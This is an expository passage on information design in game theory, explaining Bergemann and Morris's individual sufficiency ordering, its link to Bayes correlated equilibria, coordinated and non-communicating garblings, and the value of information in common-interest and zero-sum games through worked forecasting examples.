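Giving players extra signals can remove Bayes correlated equilibria but never add them. This ranks two structures when one contains all the signals of the other, which is rare. For example, a player who sees a forecast that is right 76 per cent of the time does not usually also see a different forecast that is right 75 per cent of the time. Bergemann and Morris therefore defined a relation called *individual sufficiency*, which can be checked for any two structures. They proved that one structure is individually sufficient for another exactly when its set of Bayes correlated equilibria is contained in the other's in every game.

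### Drawing the signals of one structure from those of another

Let $S$ have signals $t$ with distribution $\pi(t\mid\theta)$, and let $S'$ have signals $t'$ with distribution $\pi'(t'\mid\theta)$. $S$ is individually sufficient for $S'$ if some rule $\varphi(t'\mid t,\theta)$, which draws signals of $S'$ given the signals of $S$ and the state, satisfies two conditions. It must reproduce $S'$:

$$\sum_t \pi(t\mid\theta)\,\varphi(t'\mid t,\theta)\;=\;\pi'(t'\mid\theta)\quad\text{for every }\theta\text{ and }t'.$$

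It must also be belief-invariant. For each player $i$, the chance of drawing $t_i'$ may depend on his own signal $t_i$ and on nothing else:

$$\sum_{t_{-i}'}\varphi(t_i',t_{-i}'\mid t_i,t_{-i},\theta)\;=\;\varphi_i(t_i'\mid t_i).$$

The rule can use the state and everyone's signals to correlate the new signals across players. Belief invariance ensures that no single player learns anything from his new signal. Bergemann and Morris (2014), in *The Comparison of Information Structures in Games*, trace this to a fact about conditional independence that Blackwell stated in 1951. If the distribution of $t_i'$ given $t_i$ does not depend on the state or the others' signals, then a player who knows $t_i$ has the same belief about them whether or not he also sees $t_i'$.

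Han, Kaido and Magnolfi (2026), in *Testing Information Ordering for Strategic Agents*, state the definition using a combined structure, in which every player sees both $t_i$ and $t_i'$. Two structures can be combined in many ways, because $S$ and $S'$ do not determine how their signals are correlated with each other. Individual sufficiency requires only that, in one of these combinations, each $t_i'$ is uninformative for a player who knows $t_i$.

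The 76 per cent forecaster passes this test against the 75 per cent forecaster, because reversing its forecast one time in 52 lowers its accuracy to 75 per cent. If each firm in the investment game has its own forecaster, the rule reverses the two forecasts independently. If both firms read the same forecast, the rule has to reverse it for both at once, or they would sometimes read different forecasts. Gossner's players could not coordinate the reversals, because each randomises alone.

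Individual sufficiency does not rank a public forecast against two private ones when all three are right three times in four. A rule that turns a 75 per cent forecast into another of the same accuracy must leave it unchanged. Applied to the public forecast, the rule would give both firms the same reading every time, whereas the private forecasts differ 3/8 of the time. Converting the private forecasts into the public one fails as well.

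A sufficiently accurate public forecast does rank above the private ones. If it is right with probability $q$, the rule must reverse it for each firm with probability $\varepsilon=(q-\tfrac34)/(2q-1)$ to bring the accuracy down to 3/4. The two firms' readings then differ at most $2\varepsilon$ of the time. They have to differ 3/8 of the time, so $\varepsilon$ must be at least 3/16 and $q$ at least 0.9. At exactly 90 per cent, the following rule works:

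| Public forecast | Both firms get "up" | Only firm 1 gets "up" | Only firm 2 gets "up" | Both get "down" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up | 5/8 | 3/16 | 3/16 | 0 |
| down | 0 | 3/16 | 3/16 | 5/8 |

Under High demand, for example, both firms get "up" with probability 0.9 · 5/8 = 9/16, as they do with independent private forecasts.

### Why the better-informed players have the smaller set

The theorem states that $S$ is individually sufficient for $S'$ if and only if, in every basic game, every Bayes correlated equilibrium outcome under $S$ is also one under $S'$. The structure that gives players more information therefore has the smaller set of equilibrium outcomes.

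Suppose that $S$ is individually sufficient for $S'$, and let $\sigma$ be a Bayes correlated equilibrium under $S$. Imagine that nature draws the state and the signals $t$, that the mediator recommends actions according to $\sigma$, and that $\varphi$ separately draws $t'$. Given $t$ and the state, the new signals and the recommendations are independent. Now suppose the players see only $t'$ and their recommendations. A mediator who knows $t'$ and the state can produce the same recommendations with the decision rule

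$$\sigma'(a\mid t',\theta)\;=\;\frac{\sum_t\pi(t\mid\theta)\,\varphi(t'\mid t,\theta)\,\sigma(a\mid t,\theta)}{\pi'(t'\mid\theta)} .$$

The players take the same actions in each state as before, so the outcome is unchanged. To check obedience, write $\Delta_i$ for what player $i$ gains by taking the recommended action $a_i$ instead of some alternative. Then

$$\sum_{\theta,\,t_{-i}',\,a_{-i}}\psi\,\pi'\,\sigma'\,\Delta_i\;=\;\sum_{t_i}\varphi_i(t_i'\mid t_i)\sum_{\theta,\,t_{-i},\,a_{-i}}\psi\,\pi\,\sigma\,\Delta_i\;\ge\;0 .$$

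Each inner sum on the right is nonnegative by the obedience inequality for a player who has $t_i$ in the original equilibrium. The left-hand side is the sum of these terms weighted by $\varphi_i(t_i'\mid t_i)$, which belief invariance lets us take outside the inner sum. If the weights also depended on the state, they could be larger in states where obeying is a mistake, and the weighted sum could be negative.

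With a 90 per cent public forecast, both firms can invest after "up" and stay out after "down". Firms with 75 per cent private forecasts can do the same with the help of the new mediator, who follows their forecasts when these agree. When they disagree, he tells both firms to invest with probability 0.9 under High demand and 0.1 under Low. A firm told to invest then believes that demand is High with probability 0.9, whether its own forecast was "up" or "down", and expects 0.9·3 − 0.1·2 = 2.5 from obeying. The private forecasts do not restrict the mediator here, because his advice is accurate enough that firms follow it even when it contradicts their own forecasts.

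### A finite game that detects every failure

Conversely, if $S$ is not individually sufficient for $S'$, then some game has an outcome that is possible under $S$ but not under $S'$. A particular game may not reveal the difference. In the investment game, public and private forecasts of 75 per cent accuracy both limit the chance of joint investment under Low demand to 5/8, although the two structures are unranked. The proof, like that of Gossner's theorem, uses a game designed to reveal the players' beliefs, which now include beliefs about the state.

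Each player reports a signal from $S$. Let $x$ stand for the state together with the others' reports, and let $p_i(x\mid t_i)$ be the belief about $x$ that a player with signal $t_i$ holds under $S$ when the others report truthfully. A player who reports $t_i$ is paid as if he had submitted this belief to the quadratic scoring rule. If his true belief is $q$, he therefore loses $d^2=\sum_x\big(q(x)-p_i(x\mid t_i)\big)^2$ compared with a report that matches $q$ exactly. As in the finite game of Brooks and colleagues, he may also attach one small bet to his report, and he will want to do so if the report does not match his belief. For any $x$, he can bet that it will happen or that it will not, at odds that are fair if his belief is $p_i(\cdot\mid t_i)$. Betting that $x$ will happen brings him

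$$c\,\big[q(x)-p_i(x\mid t_i)\big]$$

on average, and betting against it brings the negative of this amount.

Under $S$, truthful reports without bets form an equilibrium if the stake $c$ is small. A player who reported a signal with a different belief, at distance $d$ from their own, would lose $d^2$ on the scoring rule and gain at most $cd$ from the bet. This deviation is not profitable if $c$ is no larger than the smallest distance between two different beliefs that the same player may hold.

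Now suppose the same outcome is possible under $S'$. Some mediator then recommends reports to players who have the signals $t'$, and they obey without betting. A player who sees $t_i'$ and hears the recommendation "report $t_i$" could take either side of every bet. Since he takes none, his belief about the state and the others' reports must be exactly $p_i(\cdot\mid t_i)$. This is the belief that $t_i$ alone would give him, so $t_i'$ adds nothing to it. The recommended reports have the same distribution in each state as the signals of $S$, so together with $t'$ they form the required combination of the two structures. In terms of the mediator's decision rule,

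$$\varphi(t'\mid t,\theta)\;=\;\frac{\pi'(t'\mid\theta)\,\sigma'(t\mid t',\theta)}{\pi(t\mid\theta)} ,$$

and this rule reproduces $S'$ and is belief-invariant. For combinations of signals that never occur in state $\theta$, one can draw each $t_i'$ independently from $\varphi_i(\cdot\mid t_i)$.

The number of reports and bets is finite, so a single finite game is enough. Without the bets, one could let players choose forecasts from ever finer grids and take a limit.

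The proof works for any prior that gives every state positive probability, and the definition of individual sufficiency does not mention the prior. Inclusion in all games with one such prior therefore implies inclusion in all games with any other. Because of the bets, the frequency of each combination of reports also determines the joint distribution of the reports and the state, so inclusion need only hold for the distributions of actions. Han and colleagues state the theorem in this form, which suits researchers who observe what firms did but not the state. The theorem still requires inclusion across all games, because in a single game the sets can be nested by accident.

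### What the players know together

With one player, belief invariance means that $\varphi$ cannot depend on the state, so it is an ordinary garbling and individual sufficiency is Blackwell's relation. *Complementary Information Sources* (2026) gives a short proof of Blackwell's theorem that also covers infinite, compact action sets.

Applied to the players' pooled signals, Blackwell's relation ranks $S$ above $S'$ if someone who saw all the signals of $S$ could produce those of $S'$ by adding noise. Bergemann and Morris point out in their survey that this condition neither implies individual sufficiency nor follows from it.

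One structure can be individually sufficient for another even when adding noise to its pooled signals cannot produce the other's pooled signals. The two coins that agree in state 0 and differ in state 1 are an example. They are individually sufficient for no signals, since the rule can discard them. No signals are also individually sufficient for the coins, because a rule that depends on the state can generate both coins. This rule is belief-invariant, since each player gets heads half the time in either state. The theorem then implies that the coins and no signals have the same Bayes correlated equilibrium outcomes in every game. But anyone who saw both coins would know the state, and adding noise to no signals cannot reveal it.

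The same example shows why the definition refers to the others' signals in $S$. In the survey, Bergemann and Morris informally state the condition in terms of the state and the others' signals in the *latter* structure, which is $S'$. Read literally, this condition is stricter, and the structure with no signals would fail it, because a player who sees heads learns that the other coin shows heads in state 0 and tails in state 1. He could not know this without seeing his own coin.

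In the other direction, suppose that only player 1 knows the state under $S$, and only player 2 knows it under $S'$. In both structures the players' pooled signals reveal the state, so each satisfies the pooled condition against the other. But neither is individually sufficient for the other. Player 2 has no signal under $S$, and a rule can give him one that reveals the state only if the rule itself depends on the state. If both players are paid for guessing the state correctly, player 2 is always right under $S'$ but may be right only half the time under $S$.

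That failure is unsurprising, because player 2 knows less under $S$. But individual sufficiency can also fail when *every* player knows more about the state. Suppose that under $S$ each firm has a private forecaster who is right 99 per cent of the time, with independent errors, and that under $S'$ both firms see a public forecast that is right 51 per cent of the time. Either private forecast alone could be garbled into a 51 per cent forecast, so the pooled condition also holds. But both firms must see the same public forecast. Belief invariance therefore requires the chance that this forecast is "up" to depend only on firm 1's private forecast, and also only on firm 2's. All four combinations of private forecasts can occur, so the chance must be constant. The public forecast that the rule produces is then uninformative, so the rule does not reproduce $S'$.

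The game with reports and bets shows how this affects behaviour. Under the private forecasts, each firm can report its forecast truthfully without betting. A firm that reports "up" believes that demand is High with probability 0.99 and that the other firm will report "down" with probability 0.0198. Likewise, a firm that reports "down" believes that demand is Low with probability 0.99 and that the other firm will report "up" with probability 0.0198.

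Suppose the firms have read "up" in the 51 per cent public forecast, and a mediator tries to produce the same reports. The probability that firm 1 reports "up" and firm 2 reports "down" would have to equal 0.0198 times the probability that firm 1 reports "up", and also 0.0198 times the probability that firm 2 reports "down". Firm 1 must therefore report "up" as often as firm 2 reports "down". The firms' beliefs about demand also require them to report "up" equally often, because for each firm the probability of High demand is 0.01 plus 0.98 times the probability that it reports "up". Each firm must then report "up" exactly half the time, which makes High demand 50 per cent likely. But both firms know from the public forecast that it is 51 per cent likely, so at least one will take a bet.

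The public forecast reveals little, but what it reveals is common knowledge. Private forecasts that can err never make what they reveal common knowledge, however accurate they are. In a ranking where extra information gives players extra reasons to disobey, common knowledge must count as information in its own right.

### Rules that may not use the state

A belief-invariant rule $\varphi$ can produce the two coins from nothing only if it depends on the state $\theta$. If it depends only on the signals $t$, Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya call it a non-communicating garbling. Such a garbling satisfies the definition of individual sufficiency and also the pooled condition, since it only adds noise to the players' combined signals.

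The table compares the different rules in three cases. "The two coins" are the ones that jointly reveal the state.

| How the rule may draw the new signals | No signals into a public coin toss | No signals into the two coins | Only player 1 knows the state into only player 2 knows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each player separately, from his own signal | No | No | No |
| Jointly, from all signals, with belief invariance | Yes | No | No |
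| Jointly, from all signals and the state, with belief invariance (individual sufficiency) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Jointly, from all signals, without belief invariance (pooled sufficiency) | Yes | No | Yes |

The appropriate rule depends on the solution concept. Lagziel and colleagues point out that in the results of Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya, the kind of garbling changes with the solution concept. For example, the two coins are still useful alongside a mediator who knows only the signals, but unnecessary if the mediator also knows the state.

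The rule $\varphi$ also connects the theorem to what players could achieve if incentives did not matter. Suppose a mediator who knows the state and all the signals recommends actions under a belief-invariant rule, which the players follow even against their interest. If $S$ is individually sufficient for $S'$, he can bring about every outcome under $S$ that he can under $S'$, because he can draw the signals $t'$ himself and then recommend what he would have recommended after $t'$. The combined rule is still belief-invariant. Conversely, suppose he can bring about every outcome under $S$ that he can under $S'$, whatever actions are available. If the available actions are to announce a signal of $S'$, then he must be able to make the players announce exactly the signals of $S'$, and his decision rule is the required $\varphi$.

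Individual sufficiency therefore enlarges the set of outcomes the players could bring about without new information and shrinks the set they would accept when a mediator can give them any information. Bergemann and Morris state this as an equivalence between a statistical ordering, a feasibility ordering and an incentive ordering.

### Equal rank and equal belief hierarchies

According to Bergemann and Morris, two structures are individually sufficient for each other if and only if they give the players the same beliefs and higher-order beliefs about the state. They can then differ only in redundant signals. The claim is correct for finite structures with a common prior, provided that "the same" also means that each combination of the players' belief hierarchies occurs equally often under both structures in any given state.

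The proviso matters when several public announcements are possible. Suppose one forecaster publishes a forecast that is 75 per cent accurate half the time and otherwise announces that he has none, while a second publishes such a forecast two times in three. Under either forecaster, the announcement makes it common knowledge that the probability of High demand is 3/4, 1/2 or 1/4, so the possible hierarchies are the same. But the second forecaster is more informative, because he could imitate the first by withholding a quarter of his forecasts, while the first has no way to imitate him.

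To see that equal hierarchies imply equal rank, we can consider the merged structure, in which each player's signal is his hierarchy. $S$ is individually sufficient for it, because the players can reproduce it faithfully. The merged structure is also individually sufficient for $S$, by the rule that draws the original signals with their probabilities in $S$ conditional on the state and the hierarchies. This rule is belief-invariant because, given a player's own hierarchy, his signal in $S$ carries no further information about the state or the others' hierarchies. Composing two belief-invariant rules gives another, so individual sufficiency is transitive. Two structures with the same merged structure are therefore individually sufficient for each other. Morris and Ui use the same decomposition, which they take from Liu, to construct games that differ from a given one only by a correlating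 device.

For the other direction, suppose that $S$ and $S'$ are individually sufficient for each other. Combine them so that $t_i'$ adds nothing to $t_i$, and let $x_i$ and $x_i'$ be the probabilities that player $i$ gives to some state after $t_i$ and after $t_i'$. Then $x_i'$ is the average of $x_i$ over the signals $t_i$ that may accompany $t_i'$, and it follows that

$$E\big[x_i^2\big]\;=\;E\big[x_i'^{\,2}\big]+E\big[(x_i-x_i')^2\big].$$

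Averaging makes beliefs less spread out unless it leaves them unchanged. Since $S'$ is also individually sufficient for $S$, the beliefs under $S'$ must be at least as spread out as those under $S$. The last term is therefore zero, and the two signals always give player $i$ the same belief about the state. The same is true of the other players. In the combination, the others' beliefs about the state are therefore the same under both structures, so the same calculation applies to the probability that player $i$ gives to an event about the state and those beliefs. Second-order beliefs are then equal too, and repeating the argument shows that beliefs are equal at every level.

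A strict ranking can be described in similar terms. If $S$ is individually sufficient for $S'$, giving the players both sets of signals produces an expansion of $S'$ with the same belief hierarchies as $S$, because $t_i'$ adds no information for a player who knows $t_i$. So $S$ ranks above $S'$ exactly when some expansion of $S'$ has the same hierarchies as $S$. Adding signals to the lower structure, and then removing or adding redundancies, gives the higher one. This is why Han and colleagues can treat expansion and individual sufficiency as the same ordering once they count structures with equal hierarchies as one.

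Nash inclusion and individual sufficiency therefore never both rank the same two structures strictly. If one structure induces all the Bayes Nash outcomes of another in every game, the two have the same belief hierarchies, so individual sufficiency ranks them equal. Structures that individual sufficiency ranks strictly have different hierarchies, so neither induces all of the other's Bayes Nash outcomes in every game.

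### Correlation that the ranking ignores

When payoffs are known, all structures have the same rank. With a single state, the rule can draw the signals of $S'$ independently of those of $S$, so every structure is individually sufficient for every other. In Chicken, the set of Bayes correlated equilibria contains all the correlated equilibria, whatever device the players have. The ranking therefore does not distinguish private recommendations from public announcements, although the players can do better with private recommendations.

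The ranking also ignores the benefit of the two coins. Two allies about to play the game in which the coins raise each player's payoff from 1/2 to 1 would each pay up to half a unit for them if they expected to use them well. Under individual sufficiency, they have no reason to pay anything. Han and colleagues defend ignoring such differences by arguing that structures with the same beliefs lead to the same actions, so data cannot distinguish them. This is true of the sets of Bayes correlated equilibria, which their test relies on, but not of Bayes Nash play by people who are known to have no other signals, since only players with the coins can match their actions to the state.

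The omission is a defect if the analyst knows that the players cannot coordinate except through the information structure, because the ranking then ignores something that affects both their behaviour and their payoffs. If the players may always have some way to coordinate that she cannot see, she should not rank a structure higher for providing one, and it makes sense to let the equilibrium concept account for correlation, as Bergemann and colleagues do.

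Many pairs of structures remain unranked, even among those with different hierarchies. Han and colleagues consider firms that each know their own costs and decide whether to enter a market. Full information about everybody's costs ranks above a structure in which firm 1 also knows firm 2's costs, which ranks above one in which each firm knows only its own. But if the costs are independent, the structure in which firm 1 also knows firm 2's costs and the one in which firm 2 also knows firm 1's are unranked, because each structure gives one firm a reason to disobey that the other structure does not. Two structures are also unranked whenever moving from one to the other makes one player better informed and another less so, or makes every player better informed about the state but removes something that was common knowledge.

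## What the rankings say about the value of information

An information structure can be better for a group of players in several senses. It may allow more equilibria. It may have a better best equilibrium, judged by one player's payoff or by some combination of everyone's payoffs. Or it may make every player better off, meaning that each gets at least as much in every equilibrium under the new structure as in any under the old one. The last two senses coincide for a single decision maker, because all his optimal strategies give him the same payoff, but they differ in games. Neither inclusion ranking implies that every player is better off.

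| | $S$ is richer than $S'$ | $S$ is individually sufficient for $S'$ |
|---|---|---|
| Notion of equilibrium | Bayes Nash | Bayes correlated |
| Set of outcomes under $S$ | At least as large | At most as large |
| A player's best equilibrium payoff | At least as high | At most as high |
| A player's worst equilibrium payoff | At most as high | At least as high |
| Every player better off in any equilibrium | Does not follow | Does not follow |

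The payoff rows follow from the row about outcomes, because enlarging a set cannot lower its maximum or raise its minimum. Gossner is referring to best payoffs when he remarks that a richer structure can make all players as well off as a poorer one. Under Bayes correlated equilibrium, more information shrinks the set of outcomes, so it cannot lower a player's worst payoff or raise his best.

With one player, the worst Bayes correlated equilibrium payoff is the payoff from using the signal alone, because the player can always ignore the mediator and the mediator may add no information. Ranking experiments by this payoff in all decision problems therefore gives Blackwell's ranking. The best payoff does not depend on the signal, because the mediator can always reveal the state. For example, if the player guesses which of two equally likely states is true using a signal of accuracy $q$, his probability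 of being right ranges from $q$ to 1 across Bayes correlated equilibria.

With several players, the best equilibrium payoff can be lower under an information structure that ranks higher by individual sufficiency. Suppose Hirshleifer's two farmers, who have square-root utility, share the harvest equally if both agree to. If they don't know the weather, both can agree, and each expects 7.07. Announcing the weather first gives a higher-ranked structure, but the farmer who is about to harvest 100 sacks then gets 10 by refusing and 7.07 by sharing, so they never share and each expects 5. Without the announcement, 5 is the lowest payoff a farmer can expect in any Bayes correlated equilibrium, because a farmer can secure it by refusing to share.

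A higher worst payoff still gives some protection to a player who is unsure what the others know. In the card-guessing game, player 1 expects 3 when nobody sees the card and 2 when both players do. But if player 1 has not seen the card and does not know whether player 2 has, he risks being in the case where only player 2 has seen it, in which he expects only 1. Seeing the card guarantees him 2, since he can name the true colour.

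### Players who want the same thing

A ranking by payoffs has to restrict the class of games. Suppose all players receive the same payoff $u(a,\theta)$. The best combination of strategies is then an equilibrium, so the best equilibrium payoff under $S$ is

$$V(S)\;=\;\max_{\beta}\;\sum_{\theta,\,t}\psi(\theta)\,\pi(t\mid\theta)\,u\big(\beta_1(t_1),\dots,\beta_n(t_n),\theta\big).$$

Lehrer and colleagues called $S$ better than $S'$ if $V(S)\ge V(S')$ in every such game. Their condition for this uses a *coordinated garbling*, in which the players share a random draw $r$ and each then garbles his own signal by a rule that may depend on $r$:

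$$q(t'\mid t)\;=\;\sum_r\lambda(r)\prod_i b_i^r(t_i'\mid t_i).$$

For example, the rule that turned a 90 per cent accurate public forecast into two 75 per cent accurate private forecasts is a coordinated garbling. The shared draw determines whether only player 1, only player 2 or neither player reverses the forecast.

By the theorem for Nash equilibrium, $S$ is better than $S'$ exactly when $S'$ is a coordinated garbling of $S$. Suppose first that $S'$ is such a garbling, and take the best strategies under $S'$. Players who have $S$ can garble their signals and then play those strategies. Their expected payoff, averaged over the shared draw $r$, is $V(S')$, so at least one value of $r$ gives them $V(S')$ or more. They can agree on that value in advance, so they don't need the shared draw.

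For the converse, the structures that coordinated garbling can produce from $S$ with the signals of $S'$ form a closed set, which is convex because the garbling uses a shared draw. If $S'$ lies outside this set, a hyperplane separates them, so there are numbers $u(t',\theta)$ whose expected value is higher under $S'$ than under any structure in the set. Consider a game in which each player announces a signal of $S'$, and everyone receives the payoff $u(t',\theta)$ when the announcements are $t'$ and the state is $\theta$. Players who have $S'$ can announce their signals truthfully. If the players have $S$ instead, any strategies they use amount to garbling their signals independently, which produces a structure in the set, so their expected payoff is lower.

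The game with actions A and B from the two-coin example is of this kind. In that game, every garbling of no signals yields a payoff of 1/2 and the coins yield 1, so the game's payoffs can serve as the separating numbers.

Lehrer and colleagues also considered the belief invariant Bayesian solution, in which the mediator knows the players' signals but not the state. Under this solution, $S$ is better than $S'$ exactly when a *non-communicating garbling* turns $S$ into $S'$. Such a garbling is a belief-invariant rule $q(t'\mid t)$ that may depend on all the players' signals together but not on the state.

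The same proof works when the mediator's recommendations replace the players' independent strategies. The possible rules again form a closed, convex set. The best rule is an equilibrium, because if a player could gain by disobeying it, building that deviation into the rule would produce a better belief-invariant rule.

Every coordinated garbling is non-communicating, but the converse is false. In Milchtaich's example, the players should choose matching actions only if both see plus. Let the state be the pair of signs. In a second structure, each player also sees a fair coin. The two coins agree if both signs are plus and differ otherwise. Each coin lands heads half the time whatever the signs are, so a non-communicating garbling can add the coins to the original structure. The players therefore earn 1 with either structure under the belief invariant Bayesian solution. Under Nash equilibrium,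 they earn at most 3/4 with the signs alone and 1 with the coins.

A coordinated garbling, like any non-communicating garbling, satisfies the definition of individual sufficiency. So if one structure is better than another in every common-interest game, it is individually sufficient for the other and has a smaller set of Bayes correlated equilibria. The two coins show that individual sufficiency does not guarantee a higher payoff, since it ranks them equal to no signals.

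Two private forecasters who are each right 99 per cent of the time are not individually sufficient for one public forecast that is right 51 per cent of the time. The link therefore implies that players do better with the public forecast in some common-interest game. Suppose two allies each announce High or Low. Each earns 1 if both are right, loses 1 if both are wrong, and loses 100 if they disagree. If they follow the public forecast, they expect 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02. If they follow their private forecasts, they disagree 1.98 per cent of the time and expect 0.98 − 1.98 = −1. Their best plan with the private forecasts is to ignore them and always make the same announcement, which is worth 0.

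*Similarity of Information in Games* (2026) compares pairs of information structures in coordination games where players decide whether to participate. Each player's signals have the same probabilities under both structures. In the proof, a player who receives some signal thinks others are less likely to have high signals too under the first structure than under the second. The paper then constructs a game in which participating after high signals is an equilibrium only under the second structure.

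The investment game becomes such a game if a firm that invests alone loses 5 instead of 1. With a public forecast of 75 per cent accuracy, investing after "up" is still worth 7/4 to each firm. With private forecasts of the same accuracy, a firm that sees "up" would expect −5/16 from investing if its partner also invested after "up", so it is no longer an equilibrium for both firms to invest after "up".

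### Players with opposite interests

In a zero-sum game, player 2 loses whatever player 1 wins. All equilibria give player 1 the same expected payoff, called the *value* of the game, and he has a strategy that guarantees him this value whatever player 2 does. If he receives more information, he can ignore it and use that strategy, so he gets at least the old value even if player 2 knows what he has learned. In the card-guessing game, by contrast, guessing at random earns player 1 his 3 dollars only if player 2 contradicts him.

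Information for both players together has no such guarantee. In an example by Lehrer and Rosenberg (2003), in *What restrictions do Bayesian games impose on the value of information?*, two states are possible, which we can take to be equally likely. Player 1 chooses a row and receives the number in the cell:

$$\text{state 1: }\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \text{state 2: }\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

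Gensbittel, Peski and Renault (2019), in *The Large Space of Information Structures*, use another game with two equally likely states:

$$\text{blue: }\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\-3/5&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \text{red: }\begin{pmatrix}1&-3/5\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The value to player 1 depends on who knows the state:

| Who knows the state | States 1 and 2 | Blue and red |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1/3 | 1/10 |
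| Only player 1 | 1/2 | 1/5 |
| Only player 2 | 1/4 | −3/10 |
| Both | 1/4 | 0 |

In both games, player 1 never loses when only he learns more, and never gains when only player 2 does. Telling both players the state hurts him in each game, though it would help him if player 2 had only one action. Player 2's knowledge of the state makes his own worth less in one game and more in the other. In the game with states 1 and 2, he gains 1/6 from learning the state if she doesn't know it and nothing if she does. In the game with states blue and red, he gains 1/10 if she doesn't know it and 3/10 if she does.

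His play in the blue state also depends on whether she knows the state. If both know that it is blue, he plays the top row, because she plays left and he would lose 3/5 by playing the bottom row. If only he knows the state, he plays the bottom row in blue and the top row in red, and averages 1/5 whichever column she chooses.

Peski (2008), in *Comparison of information structures in zero-sum games*, found when player 1 prefers $S$ to $S'$ in *every* zero-sum game, a problem that Gossner and Mertens had left open. The condition is that garbling player 1's signals in $S$ and player 2's signals in $S'$ can make the two structures identical. That is, there are rules $b_1$ and $b_2$ such that for all $t_1$, $t_2$ and $\theta$,

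$$\sum_{s_1}\pi(s_1,t_2\mid\theta)\,b_1(t_1\mid s_1)\;=\;\sum_{s_2}\pi'(t_1,s_2\mid\theta)\,b_2(t_2\mid s_2).$$

The left-hand side is $S$ made worse for player 1. The right-hand side is $S'$ made worse for player 2, which is better for player 1. If the two sides are equal, player 1 gets at least as much under $S$ as under this common structure, and at least as much under the common structure as under $S'$.

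The converse again uses a separating hyperplane. Let $A$ be the set of structures obtained by garbling player 1's signals in $S$, and $B$ the set obtained by garbling player 2's signals in $S'$. If no structure is in both sets, there are payoffs $g(t_1,t_2,\theta)$ with a higher expected value at every structure in $B$ than at any in $A$. Suppose each player announces a signal and player 1 receives $g$ from player 2. Under $S'$, player 1 can announce his signal truthfully, and whatever player 2 does amounts to garbling hers, so the result is in $B$. Under $S$, player 2 can announce truthfully, so the result is in $A$ whatever player 1 does. The game's value to player 1 is therefore higher under $S'$, so he does not prefer $S$ in every game.

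Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel extended the theorem to continuous signals and gave a simpler condition for signals that are independent once the state is fixed. Player 1 prefers $S$ to $S'$ in every game exactly when his signals in $S'$ are a garbling of his signals in $S$, and player 2's signals in $S$ are a garbling of hers in $S'$. Suppose each player has a private forecaster of this kind who is right 75 per cent of the time. If both are replaced with forecasters who are right 76 per cent of the time, the old and new structures are unranked for player 1, because his opponent's information improves as well.

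In zero-sum games, a player's own information cannot hurt him, but there are few other restrictions on how payoffs depend on information. Lehrer and Rosenberg considered information that tells a player which of several groups of states contains the true one. If only player 1 receives it, any pattern of payoffs is possible as long as finer information never lowers his payoff. If both players receive it, the only requirement is that the value be a sum with one term for each group, so successive public announcements can alternately help and hurt player 1. *Evaluating Information in Zero-Sum Games with Incomplete Information on Both Sides* covers the case in which both players have private information, where the possible value functions are exactly those that increase for each player with his own information and are concave in the conditional probabilities.

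Bassan and colleagues add that the players must share a prior. Suppose two people bet one dollar on a race, and each believes that his own horse will win with probability 3/4. Each expects to gain half a dollar, so their expected gains do not add up to zero, even though money only passes from one to the other. If one openly learns the result before betting, the other refuses to bet, and the informed one gains nothing.

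### How much a change of information can matter

Gensbittel and colleagues use zero-sum games to measure differences between structures as well as to rank them. Their *value-based distance* is the largest difference that a change of structure can make to player 1's payoff:

$$d(S,S')\;=\;\sup_g\,\big|\mathrm{val}(S,g)-\mathrm{val}(S',g)\big| ,$$

where $g$ ranges over all finite zero-sum games with payoffs between −1 and 1. It is an upper limit on what anyone who doesn't yet know the game should pay to move from one structure to the other. It does not give each structure a score of its own. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) recalls that Radner and Stiglitz rejected all such scores, because they put every pair of structures in order, and someone making a decision would sometimes do better with the lower-scoring one.

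One can compute the distance from the two sets in the proof of Peski's theorem. The most player 1 can gain by moving from $S$ to $S'$ equals the smallest total difference in probability between a structure in the first set and one in the second. This gain is zero exactly when the sets meet, which is Peski's condition. For finite structures, one can therefore find the gain by a convex minimisation over two garblings instead of a search through all games.

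In the earlier example, the private forecasters are right 75 per cent of the time in one structure and 76 per cent in the other. If player 1 earns 1 for guessing the state correctly and loses 1 otherwise, and player 2 has no choice to make, the values are 0.50 and 0.52. No zero-sum game gives a larger difference, so the distance between the structures is 0.02. If all games are allowed, the corresponding distance is 2, the maximum.

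For a given prior, the value-based distance is at most $2(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the most likely state. With two equally likely states, this bound is 1, which is the distance between the structure in which only player 1 knows the state and the one in which only player 2 does.

Gensbittel and colleagues also asked how the value of one signal depends on others. If the players' signals are independent once the state is fixed, an extra signal for player 1 reaches its greatest possible value in a decision problem, where the opponent does nothing. Under a similar independence condition, two signals for the same player are substitutes. For example, a 75 per cent forecaster is worth up to 1/2 to someone with no other information, but a second one adds at most 3/16. It adds that much for someone who can bet one unit on either state or take a sure 1/2. He expects 1/2 from either choice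 with one forecaster, but with two he bets only when they agree, which happens 5/8 of the time, and then expects 0.8.

Signals for opposing players are complements, again under an independence condition. The most that player 1 can gain from a signal across all games does not fall, and may rise, when player 2 receives one too. His gain can still fall in a particular game, such as Lehrer and Rosenberg's, where the table shows that his signal loses its value when she is informed.

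Information that players have only jointly is worthless in a zero-sum game. Suppose each player sees one of two coins that together reveal the state. Player 1 can ignore his coin and play as he would without it. Player 2's coin alone tells her nothing about the state, so he can still secure the old value. She can do the same, so the value does not change. This is consistent with a more general result. *The Value of Information in Zero-Sum Games* (Gossner and Mertens, 2020) proves that two structures give the same value in every zero-sum game exactly when they are informationally equivalent. For the structures that Gensbittel and colleagues study, the value depends only on the joint distribution of the state and the players' belief hierarchies. Two structures therefore have the same value in every zero-sum game exactly when they are equivalent under individual sufficiency.

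The difference between approximate and common knowledge also largely disappears in zero-sum games. In the e-mail version of the investment game, automatic confirmations reduced the firms' best payoff from 1.5 to 0. Suppose instead that the firms play a zero-sum game with payoffs between −1 and 1. Player 1 knows the state and can play the strategy that is optimal under common knowledge, which guarantees him the value of that game whatever player 2 believes. Player 2 can play her optimal strategy for High demand if she receives a message and the one for Low demand if she doesn't. She is wrong only if demand is High and the first message gets lost, which happens with probability 0.005. The value is therefore within 0.01 of its value under common knowledge. In general, if each player is nearly sure of the state with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, the distance from common knowledge is at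 most $20\varepsilon$.

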